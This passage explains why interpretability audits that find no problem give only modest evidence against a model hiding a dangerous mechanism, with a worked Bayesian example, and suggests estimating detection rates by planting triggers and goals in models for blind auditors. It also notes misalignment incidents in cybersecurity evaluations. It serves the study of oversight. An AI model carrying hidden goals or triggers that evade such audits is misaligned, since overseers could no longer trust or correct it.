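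The main assurances in later cards are based on how the models behave. In July, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date, based on an automated behavioural audit. In September, it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic did not use a circuit in either assessment to show that a behaviour was absent.

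Lindsey and colleagues explain why a safety case should give little weight to their methods when they find no problem. They say it would justify only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous, because the methods could easily have missed something. Suppose the initial probability of a dangerous hidden mechanism is 10 percent, and a method would find such a mechanism a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. These numbers are illustrative, and the quarter is not a measured detection rate. If the method finds nothing, the probability becomes

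(0.1 × 0.75) / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) ≈ 0.077,

or 7.7 percent. To bring it down to 1 percent, the method would have to find about 91 percent of such mechanisms. Developers could estimate this rate by planting triggers and goals in models and asking auditors who don't know what they are to look for them, though mechanisms that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find.
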